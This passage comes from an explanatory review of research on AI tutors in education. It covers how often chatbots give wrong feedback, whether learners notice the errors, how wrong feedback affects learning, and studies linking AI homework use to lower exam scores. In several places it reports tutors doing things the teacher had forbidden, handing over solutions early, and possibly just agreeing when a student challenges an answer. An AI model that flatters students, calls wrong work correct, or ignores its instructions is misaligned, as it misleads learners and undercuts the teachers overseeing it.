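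The tutor missed the error in 371 of the 603 turns in which it had one to deal with, or 61.5%. In one exchange, it told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not. In a pilot the month before, it had missed the error in 8 of 51 such turns, or 15.7%.

The pilot was much easier for the tutor. An adult in a quiet room, using a studio microphone, put one typical error at a time into a project and began each conversation by describing it. The children rarely described their errors. Almost 30% of their spoken turns were three words or shorter, and the most common was "yes". They also interrupted the tutor, and their microphones picked up other voices. Google had also released a new version of the model between the pilot and the children's sessions. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences, or show whether the model misread the screen or misheard the child.

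Serious factual errors barely rose, from 15.3% of all turns in the pilot to 17.0% in the classroom. This suggests that the tutor's information about Scratch was about as accurate in both settings, and that it had failed to keep track of what each child was doing. The 61.5% figure counts turns, so one bug the tutor kept overlooking could count many times, and the person who classified most of the turns had also taught the classes. Even so, the tutor missed errors in 22 of the 23 sessions, and in the remaining one it reported 11 errors that did not exist. Afterwards, nine of the children said they trusted its answers to always be correct, although a video had warned them that it could be wrong.

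AI tutors can still give wrong feedback when they receive the student's code directly. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier study of 14- and 15-year-olds whose voice tutor received their program and its output as text. In that study, 28.6% of the feedback was incorrect, and the tutor had particular trouble when it tried to read code aloud.

### Failures in everyday use

Classroom experiments and benchmarks show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, examined 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that university teachers had set up by writing instructions in plain language. Most of the users were students, and all were adults. The researchers sorted failures into 29 types in four groups:

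- Factual failures include giving a wrong derivative, or grading an essay against general criteria when the teacher has supplied a marking scheme.
- Workflow failures include ignoring a question about a deadline, or skipping a step the teacher required.
- Diagnostic failures include accepting 7 × 8 = 54, or marking a valid alternative proof as wrong.
- Pedagogical failures include handing over the full solution before the student has tried, or giving hint after hint about a definition that the student only needs to look up.

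Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of conversations. The median conversation had seven messages, so the rate per reply is lower. Chatbots skipped a required step in 53.8% of conversations, did something the teacher had forbidden in 16.6%, and gave away the solution too early in 8.6%. A skipped step may be as minor as a missing closing summary, so it did not necessarily mislead anyone. An AI model did most of the labelling, and its labels closely matched the researchers' on a sample of 45 conversations.

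Liu and colleagues then added instructions to ten of the chatbots and tested them with 200 college students, half of whom used the original versions. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the originals and 2.1% with the modified versions. Solutions were given too early in 6.0% of conversations with the originals and 9.8% with the modified versions. With 100 conversations in each group, that increase could be due to chance, but the added instructions clearly did not stop the chatbots from doing the student's work.

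### Answers from people

A student who gives up a chatbot may turn to Brainly, Chegg or a classmate, so the AI figures need a human comparison. People make mistakes even in material used as a standard. Arvin cites a recheck that found errors in about 6.5% of the official answers in the multiple-choice collection used for the sycophancy tests.

Peer-supplied answers are harder to assess. Long Le, Chirag Shah and Erik Choi analysed more than ten million answers from Brainly's American and Polish sites in 2016. Their software could identify high-quality answers with over 83% accuracy, but the share of Brainly answers that are correct could be higher or lower than that. In 2008, Maxwell Harper and colleagues compared several general question-and-answer sites and found that Google Answers, where people paid for replies, usually gave better answers than the free sites. This offers some support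 for paying experts, but the study covered general questions and was done long before chatbots.

Neither study gives an error rate for homework, so we can't tell from them whether Brainly's volunteers or Chegg's paid experts are more reliable than current chatbots. An expert's qualifications make a correct answer more likely, but they don't show how often the expert is right. Any comparison would need recent answers, because chatbots have changed so much since 2023.

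Unlike a classmate, a stranger on Brainly usually doesn't know which method the teacher used in class. A stranger's mistake can also spread further, since later students may find it when they search for the same question. And a volunteer may simply paste in a chatbot's reply, which is as likely to be wrong as if the student had asked the chatbot directly.

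## Whether students notice errors, and what errors do to learning

A wrong answer does little harm to a student who spots it and looks elsewhere, as Wang Yuxin did with her physics questions. The damage depends on how many students catch the error and what the rest learn. Researchers have studied both by planting mistakes in the help learners receive, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, errors cut learners' scores by about half, but in another, people who received only wrong feedback learned more than people who received no feedback.

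### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson topics. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants were offered a small cash bonus for using it.

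Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Tiffany Li's university. Few students doing homework have as much encouragement to check as these learners did. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

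Learners may notice an error without reporting it. Some may check the textbook and carry on, while others may suspect a mistake but not feel sure enough to report it. The scores limit how often this can have happened, though. Suppose that learners who noticed and corrected an error did as well as the error-free group, at 60%, and that everyone else got the problem wrong. Half the learners would then have had to correct the error for the average to reach 30%. The true share is probably lower, because some learners who missed the error will have got the problem right anyway.

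The size of the gap should be treated with some caution because the study was quasi-experimental. It lacked the full random assignment of a randomised trial, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Learners also had the chatbot available during the scored practice problems, so the scores measure assisted performance. Someone who has just read a false statement about a topic will often get the next question on it wrong, whether or not the false idea lasts. Li and colleagues still conclude that undetected errors harmed learning and self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the work.

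Scores fell furthest among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Non-native English speakers and people who had rarely used chatbots were less likely to report errors. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

### Why novices' checks fail

Many participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already knew. This works for people who know the subject. If a chatbot says that one extreme value hardly affects the mean of a small sample, a learner who has calculated a few means will object, but a learner who is new to the idea knows nothing that conflicts with the statement and so has no reason to check it. A learner with a false belief is worse off still, because a wrong reply that matches the belief looks like confirmation. *VArsity* (2025) describes an engineering student who solved a problem before looking at ChatGPT's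 solution, got the same wrong answer, and then did not know how to proceed.

Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Li blames its fluent, confident style. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) later tried to counter that style with hedged and shorter replies. Younger learners can be just as trusting. Nine children in the Scratch study by Jacobs and colleagues believed their tutor was always right.

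Students can make some checks without knowing the subject, but these catch only some mistakes. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes that students spot errors they can look up, such as references that do not exist, but miss flawed reasoning. Challenging the chatbot is also unreliable, because if it apologises and changes its answer, it may be correcting a mistake or only agreeing with the student.

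Asking an AI the same question again can produce the same mistake. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, 100 times each, and allowed only single-letter answers. On two questions, it chose the same wrong option every time. A student who took consistency as a sign of accuracy would have been more confident in those two answers than in some of the correct ones.

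Li suggests that teachers wait to introduce chatbots until students know the basics of a concept and are revising for a test. That fits the evidence, but it is awkward advice for homework, because students most want help when they don't yet understand the concept.

### When students are looking for mistakes

Students are much better at noticing errors when someone asks them to judge an answer. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time. They had all taken or were taking a relevant course, and the survey asked them to judge every solution, which nobody does for a student working through a problem set at home.

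The same students also rejected 21% of the correct solutions. Suppose they checked 100 answers, four of them wrong. At the same rates, they would reject nearly all of the wrong answers and about 20 of the 96 correct ones, so five out of every six rejections would be mistakes. Students would probably become less suspicious if errors were that rare, but they would then miss more of them.

Students also get problems wrong when they ignore correct help. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed the conversations students had with ChatGPT while working on quiz problems. Students followed a wrong suggestion to a wrong answer 13 times, and rejected a wrong suggestion and answered correctly nine times. They ignored a correct suggestion and answered incorrectly 46 times.

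Long solutions are harder to judge than multiple-choice answers. In *VArsity*, 30 students had to analyse a ChatGPT solution that contained three errors and addressed a power engineering problem. Eleven found all three errors and seven found none, although the purpose of the exercise was to find errors.

It is unclear whether experience with AI helps students notice errors. Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions, whereas in the statistics study inexperienced users reported fewer errors. Neither result shows that experience caused the difference. Students who find engineering hard may use AI more and judge it less well, and with 38 students, one or two unusual people can shift a correlation.

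A simpler way to make students careful is to give them a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. Some pupils read that Maddox, the tutor's cartoon fox, could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages. The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many mistakes. It is odd that pupils asked for more hints after reading that the tutor could be wrong, though they may have wanted to check one hint against another. The fox's messages contained no errors, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps pupils catch them.

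### Wrong feedback that still taught something

Shreya Bhandari and Zachary Pardos found frequent errors in early ChatGPT's maths help, then helped to test how such errors affect learners. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 252 learners worked on twelve maths problems. One group received AI-written feedback that was always right, another feedback that was wrong half the time, a third feedback that was always wrong, and the last no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

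The always-right and always-wrong groups both learned more than the group without feedback. The always-wrong group also spent longer on the work and felt more confused than the group without feedback. The researchers think these learners realised the feedback was wrong and so thought harder about the problems. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising bad feedback, but the researchers found no sign that prior knowledge changed how much learners gained from the feedback.

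The group with half-wrong feedback did not learn significantly more than the group with none. This result is the more relevant one for homework because no tool that students use is always wrong. With about 63 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the pattern is plausible, because learners soon notice when feedback is always wrong but have to judge mixed feedback case by case.

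*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found something similar in a different task, in which people learned to predict an AI system's decisions using explanations of those decisions. During practice, they did clearly better than chance only when every explanation was correct, and not even when 85% were. This task is very different from learning algebra, but both involve working out a rule from examples, and a few false examples can make the rule hard to find.

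Steinbach and colleagues' summary of their trial is inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the group whose feedback was always wrong rated it more useful than the other two groups did, but according to another, ratings fell as errors increased. Neither finding should count as evidence that students like or dislike wrong feedback.

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, compared AI explanations with bare answers. EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, from the blog of an education software company, describes the first of their two experiments in detail. About 1,200 adults recruited online did two SAT-style practice problems, took a one-minute break and then did two new problems without help. During practice, some people saw only the correct answer, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-4. Some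 had to try each problem before seeing this help, and others saw the help first.

People who saw explanations did better on the new problems than people who saw only answers. Those who tried the problem before seeing the explanation did best, and were over 10% more accurate on the test than those who saw the explanation without trying first. About half of the people who saw GPT-4's standard explanations used its strategies in the test, so they had learned a method.

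In the second experiment, some of the explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these learned less than people who read correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues conclude that certain kinds of error may do less harm than people had thought. All four researchers worked or interned at Microsoft, which sells AI products. However, they registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

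Teachers sometimes give students what researchers call an erroneous example, a wrong solution whose mistake they must explain or correct. Nagashima and colleagues cite work on algebra by Julie Booth and others as evidence that this can build deeper understanding than studying correct solutions alone. However, students doing this exercise know the solution is wrong, whereas a chatbot presents its wrong solution as correct. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), the designers of an AI teaching assistant considered whether a tutor's errors could help students who caught them learn to think critically, but decided to keep errors to a minimum.

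### How the results could fit together

Much of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Li and colleagues found that wrong help was far worse than correct help, while Steinbach and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing wrong feedback with no feedback. Wrong feedback can be better than none and still much worse than correct feedback, and Kumar and colleagues' results fall in that order.

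The effect of errors on learning also depends on whether students see the correct answer. Everyone saw it in Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, and probably in the second. If an explanation of the cinema problem ends at 17 adult tickets but the page also gives the correct answer, 16, the student knows there is a mistake and can look for it. Students can also learn from the correct answer alone. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an experiment on AI tutoring with 400 adults, uses this as a baseline that should produce substantial learning.

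But a wrong explanation can mislead people even when they see the correct answer. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) tested this with 160 people who used AI advice to identify the architectural styles of buildings. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse once the AI was gone. They had no arithmetic to check for mistakes, and the correct answer gave them no reason to doubt the explanation.

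Some errors are easier to notice and less harmful to copy. An explanation that sets up 9*a* + 5(40 − *a*) = 264 and then subtracts badly still shows the student the right method. A slip that leads to 4*a* = 54 is easy to notice because the answer, 13.5 tickets, isn't a whole number, but one that leads to 4*a* = 68 gives 17, which looks reasonable. A false rule about means or probabilities does more damage than either slip, because the student may apply it to every later problem. Feedback that calls a wrong answer correct may be the hardest error to catch. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of AI feedback in statistics teaching, cites earlier research in which such feedback was particularly harmful because students were less likely to detect the error.

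Prior knowledge may matter less when errors are blatant, which would explain why its effect was larger in Li and colleagues' study than in Steinbach and colleagues' study. A beginner can tell that feedback is useless if it is wrong twelve times in a row, but needs to know some statistics to pick out one false statement among many true ones.

The studies also tested learning differently. Li and colleagues scored practice problems during the lesson, Steinbach and colleagues repeated the same questions, and Kumar and colleagues set new problems a minute after practice ended. Only Kumar and colleagues' test shows that people could apply a method to something new, and only after a short delay. In Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiment, the method that looked better after five minutes looked worse after a week. After a week, a student might have forgotten a false rule, or might remember the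 rule but forget the vague sense that something about it was odd.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a student receives 100 answers over a term and four are wrong, an error rate in line with the accuracy of recent models on physics questions. If the student has a 15% chance of reporting each error, they will report 0.6 errors on average (4 × 0.15). If the chances are independent, about half of such students will report none (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52).

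The effect on an average mark could still be small. In the statistics study, errors cut scores on the problems by about 35 percentage points. If each of the four wrong answers lowered the score on a different problem out of 100 by that much, the student's overall score would fall by 1.4 points (4 × 0.35). A teacher probably wouldn't notice a drop of that size in a term's marks. But the loss would be concentrated in four topics, and it would grow if later work built on them.

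A better tutor makes fewer errors, but a student may use it far more. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages. At that rate, the 8,750 messages a year that No More Marking imagines would contain about 12 errors, and about 10 would go unreported. These errors might not all matter. One of the five misquoted a pupil's answer, giving the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 when the pupil had said 3.

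A 15% reporting rate is much more useful when many students read the same answer. If 20 students read a wrong answer on a site such as Brainly and each has a 15% chance of reporting it, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. A chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, so the chance stays at 15%. Both figures are rough, because the 15% comes from adults who could earn a bonus and from errors that researchers designed.

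### An experiment that could decide between them

A randomised trial could separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time. Every student would try each problem before getting help. One group would get feedback that is always correct, a second would get feedback with an error in one reply out of 20, and a third would see only the correct answer. Half of the second group would also see the correct answer. The errors would be a mix of arithmetic slips, false rules and praise for wrong work.

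The researchers would have to measure noticing separately from reporting, for example by asking students at the end of the lesson which replies they had doubted. Asking after every reply would turn the lesson into a judging exercise like the one on which Deutsch and Oca's students did so well. The researchers would then give a closed-book test with new problems on the same day and again some weeks later, and score the topics affected by errors separately. If those scores recovered whenever students saw the correct answer, a reliable answer key would remove much of the danger. The explanations would need checking too if students still held false rules after seeing it.

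Such a trial would need many students, because a student who does 20 problems would meet only one error. It would also be ethically difficult, because the researchers could not correct the false rules until after the last test, and children would spend those weeks believing them. Human checking protected pupils from this in the LearnLM and Eedi trial, but, as No More Marking points out, it also means the trial did not show how the errors would have affected pupils working alone.

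## What happens to exam results when students use AI on their own

Students who copied their homework did worse in exams even before they could copy it from AI. In a 2010 study of physics students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Palazzo and colleagues used the time students took on online problems to detect copying. Students who copied many of the algebra problems fell further behind their classmates on similar exam questions as the semester went on. In 2020, Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang reported that the share of their students at Rutgers University who did worse on exam questions than on the related homework had risen from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017. They attributed the rise to students looking up answers online.

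As with the PISA scores, struggling students may have copied more. Two large studies from 2026 come closer to showing whether AI lowers marks. One compares students before and after they started using AI, and the other compares maths problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot with harder-to-paste ones.

### Nine schools in central China

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of school records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. The county's education bureau supplied marks from monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, along with results from the gaokao and the zhongkao, the exam that decides which high school a student can attend. Students did their main homework through an online platform, which recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment.

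These students decided for themselves whether to use AI and which tool to use. Hardly any of them used it in 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025, mostly through general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. In a survey that month, the bureau asked the students when they had started, so the researchers could match each student's marks to the month that student began using AI.

### Comparing changes

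Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups change over the same period. In this invented example, one group starts using AI and the other never does:

| | Average before | Average six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI | 98 | 80 | −18 |
| Never used AI | 100 | 97 | −3 |

AI users scored 17 points lower than non-users at the end, but they were already two points behind before anyone used AI. AI users' scores fell by 18 points, but non-users' scores also fell by three, perhaps because the later exam was harder. Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-users' change from the AI users' change, so the estimated effect of AI is −15 points (−18 − (−3)).

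This works only if the AI users' scores would have changed by the same amount as the non-users' scores had nobody used AI, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. If students turned to AI because something else was going wrong in their lives, researchers would wrongly attribute the whole fall in their marks to AI. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the two groups' scores moved together beforehand. In the Chinese data the scores did move together, and the groups' averages differed by only about 0.2%.

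Students started using AI in different months, so the researchers grouped them by starting month. They compared each group's change from the month before it started with the change among students who never used AI, then averaged the results by time since starting.

### Better homework and worse exams

Homework scores rose by 18% over about six months, while the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Monthly exam scores fell by 20%, or 1.4 standard deviations. These percentages are relative to the average score without AI, so AI users would average 56 marks on an exam where students would have averaged 70 without it.

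The fall in exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students needed time to learn how to hand their homework over to AI, and that gaps in their knowledge built up as they did so. Entrance-exam scores fell more slowly because those exams cover several years of work, and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower on the zhongkao and 18% lower on the gaokao.

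Wrong answers from AI can't explain much of this. The students' homework scores went up, and in an earlier test that Strömberg and colleagues cite, two leading Chinese models got around 90% of school questions right. So checking the answers would have done little to improve exam results.

Exam scores fell most among students who had used AI for a while. The headline figure in Zhang (2026), *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, is the effect after about half a year. The average fall over all the months since students started using AI was 13% in monthly exams and 7% in each entrance exam.

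The two-year figures also come from an unusual group, because anyone with two years' experience by June 2025 had started by mid-2023, when few students in the county used AI. Students who started later seem to have lost less. Among students five months into using AI, monthly exam scores had fallen by about 25% in early 2023 but 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers had adapted. Someone who started in 2025 may therefore never reach a 24% loss.

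The 24% and 18% figures apply to students who used AI, though *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the study, describes them as falls in overall student performance. Strömberg and colleagues combine the effect on users with the number of users to estimate that AI lowered the county's average monthly exam score by 3.4% up to June 2024 and by 9.9% by June 2025.

### Which users lost marks

Strömberg and colleagues couldn't see what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred outsourcing from how long homework took. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. The researchers therefore classed AI users who finished in less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who finished in less than 45 as outsourcing fully. By these definitions, 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing, and 50% were outsourcing fully.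 They had very high homework scores and very low exam scores.

The 81% is a share of experienced users, and the researchers never calculated what share of the lost marks outsourcing caused. The 50% leaves out non-users and recent starters, so *The 50 Percent Problem* is wrong to assume that half of all students outsourced their homework fully.

AI users who spent between 50 and 65 minutes on homework did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Their homework scores were higher than the non-users', which suggests that they used AI for the homework. They had been average students before they started using AI, so the result doesn't simply reflect greater ability. *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026), a summary of a podcast discussion, suggests that these students used AI to help with the work rather than to do it for them.

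That is plausible, but students chose how long to spend on their homework. Those who kept working for an hour may have had parents who checked on them, or may have been better at learning from a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal. If a school made everyone spend an hour on each assignment, some students could paste the questions into Doubao and wait for the hour to pass.

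These students also gained nothing in exams from using AI. *The 50 Percent Problem* reports that The Economist concluded from the study that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it intelligently. It traces this conclusion to a rise in exam scores among AI users with the longest homework times. According to Strömberg, only 20 AI users had ever averaged 75 minutes or more, each in a single month. Contractor and Reyes (2026) provide better evidence of a benefit in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They let some undergraduates use AI while learning a new topic under supervision, and those students scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI.

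In the Chinese county, exam scores fell more among students who used AI more. Students who said they used it for up to an hour a week scored about 5% lower in monthly exams after six to ten months, while those who reported five hours or more scored 30% lower. Losses were also larger in lower secondary school (24%) than in upper secondary school (17%). Teachers told the researchers that upper secondary students did more supervised work and faced tighter limits on AI.

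The third of students with the best marks before AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for the bottom third. This may be because strong students had been learning more from doing their own homework.

Teachers could easily have missed the losses, because each teacher usually sees only one subject, and a fall of this size in one subject over six months isn't very rare even among students who don't use AI. Homework marks were misleading too. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest homework scores tended to have lower exam scores.

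### Reasons for caution

A loss of 1.4 SD is extremely large for education research. In the World Bank article, Demombynes compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. *The 50 Percent Problem* puts the post-pandemic loss in American maths scores at about 0.25 SD.

Part of the difference arises because the researchers averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject do, so the same fall looks bigger in SD. In maths alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD. That is still very large, though the percentage is close to the 17% fall that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found in a randomised trial in Turkish high schools.

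The size of the effect is harder to explain, because Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI users saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, about 5% or 6% of their total study time. For that to lower their marks by 20%, students would have to learn far more per hour from homework than from lessons, or AI users would have to be putting less effort into other work too. The researchers think both are likely. Students who use AI for weekend homework may also use it for smaller tasks during the week, and those who haven't practised last week's material may follow less of this week's lesson.

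The differences between subjects are also puzzling. Two-thirds of students reported using AI for maths and 55% for English, but only 30% to 40% for other subjects. Yet scores fell most in social sciences such as politics and geography, by an average of 27%, compared with 17% in English. If outsourcing homework were the only cause, scores should have fallen most in the subjects where students used AI most. Homework may matter more in subjects that involve a lot of memorising, or students who started using AI may have put less effort into everything.

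A fall in effort could have a cause other than AI. Demombynes points out that when parents move away for work, as many do in parts of China, their children's marks often drop sharply. If some of those children also started using AI when their parents left, the study would count the whole drop as an effect of AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI lost more than 20% over six months, so such events can't explain the average effect. Demombynes agrees that they probably played a minor part.

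Five large falls is surprisingly few, though, among thousands of teenagers followed for up to three school years. Illness, bereavement and absent parents might have caused more than that. Homework times also separate the groups surprisingly neatly. The fastest AI users were far quicker than any non-user, even though copying from a classmate is quick too. Averaging over many subjects smooths out individual bad results, which may explain some of this. It would still help if other researchers could examine the records.

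The starting dates are also a weak point, because students supplied them from memory in a single survey. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered with each AI tool, but the researchers don't know how many did. If students registered long before they used a tool seriously, the early effect would look smaller. If many students gave dates that were too late, their exam scores would have begun to fall before the reported start, but they did not. Students whose marks had dropped might also have dated their AI use from the drop, which would produce a sudden change at the reported starting date even if AI had not caused it.

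Students who never used AI may be unusual too. By June 2025, four out of five of their classmates were using it, and those who never did may have had stricter parents or no phone. They resembled the users in earlier marks, family income and most other recorded characteristics, but schools don't record how strict parents are. Some students may also have lied about never using AI, since the survey reached them through their teachers. Hidden use would lower the comparison group's marks and so make the estimated harm too small.

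As a check, the researchers added students who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group. Every estimate and margin of error stayed the same to two decimal places. Adding thousands of students would normally shift the results at least slightly, so this check offers little reassurance until someone confirms that the comparison group really changed.

Henkel notes that the paper gives little information about the quality of the monthly exams, which each school's own teachers write. Teachers might have made them easier as their students fell behind, which would hide some of the loss. But the study also includes exams in which students across the county answer the same questions, and the fall on those was 23%. External examiners write and mark the entrance exams, so the result is unlikely to depend on one school's marking.

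These doubts affect the size of the loss more than its direction. Homework scores rose while exam scores fell, and a student who had only lost interest or fallen ill would not hand in better homework in less time.

### Word problems and graphs

Rismanchian and colleagues did not ask students about AI, so their study did not rely on remembered dates. They applied the same kind of comparison to maths problems on the ALEKS platform. Word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, stood in for the AI users, and graph problems, which students answer by moving points and lines on the screen, stood in for the non-users. A weaker year group or a disrupted school year should affect both kinds of problem, so the comparison removes much of its influence.

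The learning records cover 3.2 million attempts between 2015 and 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 26.9% among college students, relative to time on graph problems. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a reprinted Hechinger Report column, the average time per word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. The researchers think some students pulled the average down by spending only seconds on each problem.

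Middle-school students showed a much smaller fall of 9%, and ten- and eleven-year-olds no detectable change. This pattern is consistent with AI use, because older students do more work unsupervised and have freer access to chatbots. The timing is consistent too, because high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems before ChatGPT, and the fall reversed that trend.

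A separate set of 12.2 million responses came from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to maths courses. When students took the test unsupervised, their time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Under supervision, the estimated change was almost zero, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker under supervision too.

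To measure what students had learned, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at the second attempt at this test, which students take after practising on ALEKS. The software normally matches questions to the student, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers used only the questions assigned at random, about one in 30. This left 6,698 supervised answers. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems.

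The 95% confidence interval for that fall is 2% to 44%, so the data are consistent with anything from a trivial loss to a serious one. The researchers also relabelled the problems at random 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an effect this large. Chance did so 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when they swapped labels only between problems of similar difficulty. Researchers usually treat anything under 5% as statistically significant, so the result is borderline.

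On unsupervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could produce both a rise in unsupervised scores and a fall in supervised ones. But AI use during the unsupervised tests would be enough to explain the rise, and the fall in supervised scores could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading, which would make word problems harder without affecting graph problems as much.

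The study also can't link a student's hurried practice to that same student's wrong answers in a test, because the practice times and the test results come from different groups. *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, a conference paper from April 2026, gives limited support for such a link. In the tenth of problem types where students had sped up most, the share of material they retained in later checks fell by more than 5% on average, compared with a change of less than 0.5% for the rest. A general decline in reading would not obviously produce this pattern, but both studies used data from the ALEKS platform, so this isn't independent confirmation.

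McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, employs four of the five researchers who wrote the main ALEKS study. The findings are unflattering to the company because they imply that its software may misjudge what students know. But the researchers also recommend problems that are hard to paste into a chatbot, and ALEKS already has many. They acknowledge that this advantage may not last, because AI agents that operate a web browser could eventually solve graph problems too.

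### What a 25% fall in the odds means

FutureEd reports that the share of these word problems students got right under supervision fell from about 80% to about 60%. It describes this as roughly a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer, which does not match those percentages.

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. At 80% correct, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. A 25% fall reduces them to 3, or three right answers for every wrong one, which is 75% correct. At 60% correct, the odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5, a fall of more than 60% from 4.

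| | Odds of a correct answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point in the press report | 4.00 | 80% |
| Smallest fall in the interval (2%) | 3.92 | about 80% |
| Main estimate (25%) | 3.00 | 75% |
| Largest fall in the interval (44%) | 2.24 | 69% |
| Figure in the press report | 1.50 | 60% |

Even the largest fall in the interval leaves students well above 60%. Neither 80% nor 60% appears in the text of the study. Taking a quarter off 80 gives 60, so the column's figures may come from treating a fall in the odds as a fall in the share of correct answers. They could also come from the study's chart of yearly averages, which the column reproduces. Those averages aren't adjusted for differences between problems or for changes that affected graph problems too, so they measure something different from the 25%.

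A drop from 80% to 75% is one extra wrong answer in 20 word problems. That matters in a test that decides whether students can start a college maths course or must first take one that earns no credit, but the loss is much smaller than the headline suggests. The drop is an average over all students, including those who never used AI, so the loss among heavy users could be larger.

### Courses at an Israeli university

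University grades offer a third comparison in ordinary conditions. Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, studied about 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university. They compared courses where work such as essays and home projects made up at least 40% of the grade with courses where it made up no more than 10%. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the courses with more of this work rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to the other courses, and the chance of failing fell by about 30%.

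The researchers then compared the second-year results of students who had taken first-year courses open to AI after ChatGPT's release with those of similar students from before it. The later students scored 0.9 points higher in second-year courses where AI could help, but about half a point lower in courses that relied on laboratory work and supervised exams.

That last difference could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of 0.2. Ignoring differences between courses gives a loss of more than nine points, so a simple comparison can be badly misleading. Hausman and colleagues conclude that early experience with AI undermines the basic knowledge students need when AI is unavailable, but their estimate, though negative, is too uncertain to establish this.

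The half-point loss is much smaller than the losses in China, partly because the Israeli study measures access to AI, not use of it. The researchers estimate that in the first year after ChatGPT's release, using AI affected students' home-assessed grades about three and a half times as much as having access to it did. Multiplying half a point by the same factor gives a loss of less than two points. The Israeli students were also adults who had finished school, and the Chinese study found smaller losses among older students.

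Standardised grading could hide a bigger loss. In some of the university's courses, lecturers adjust marks to fit a set average or spread, so a whole class could learn less without its average grade changing.

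## Experiments comparing direct answers with hints

The students in the Chinese county chose their own tools. In a randomised trial, researchers can instead give one group a chatbot that gives answers on request and another a tutor that gives hints, then have both groups sit the same exam without help.

### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

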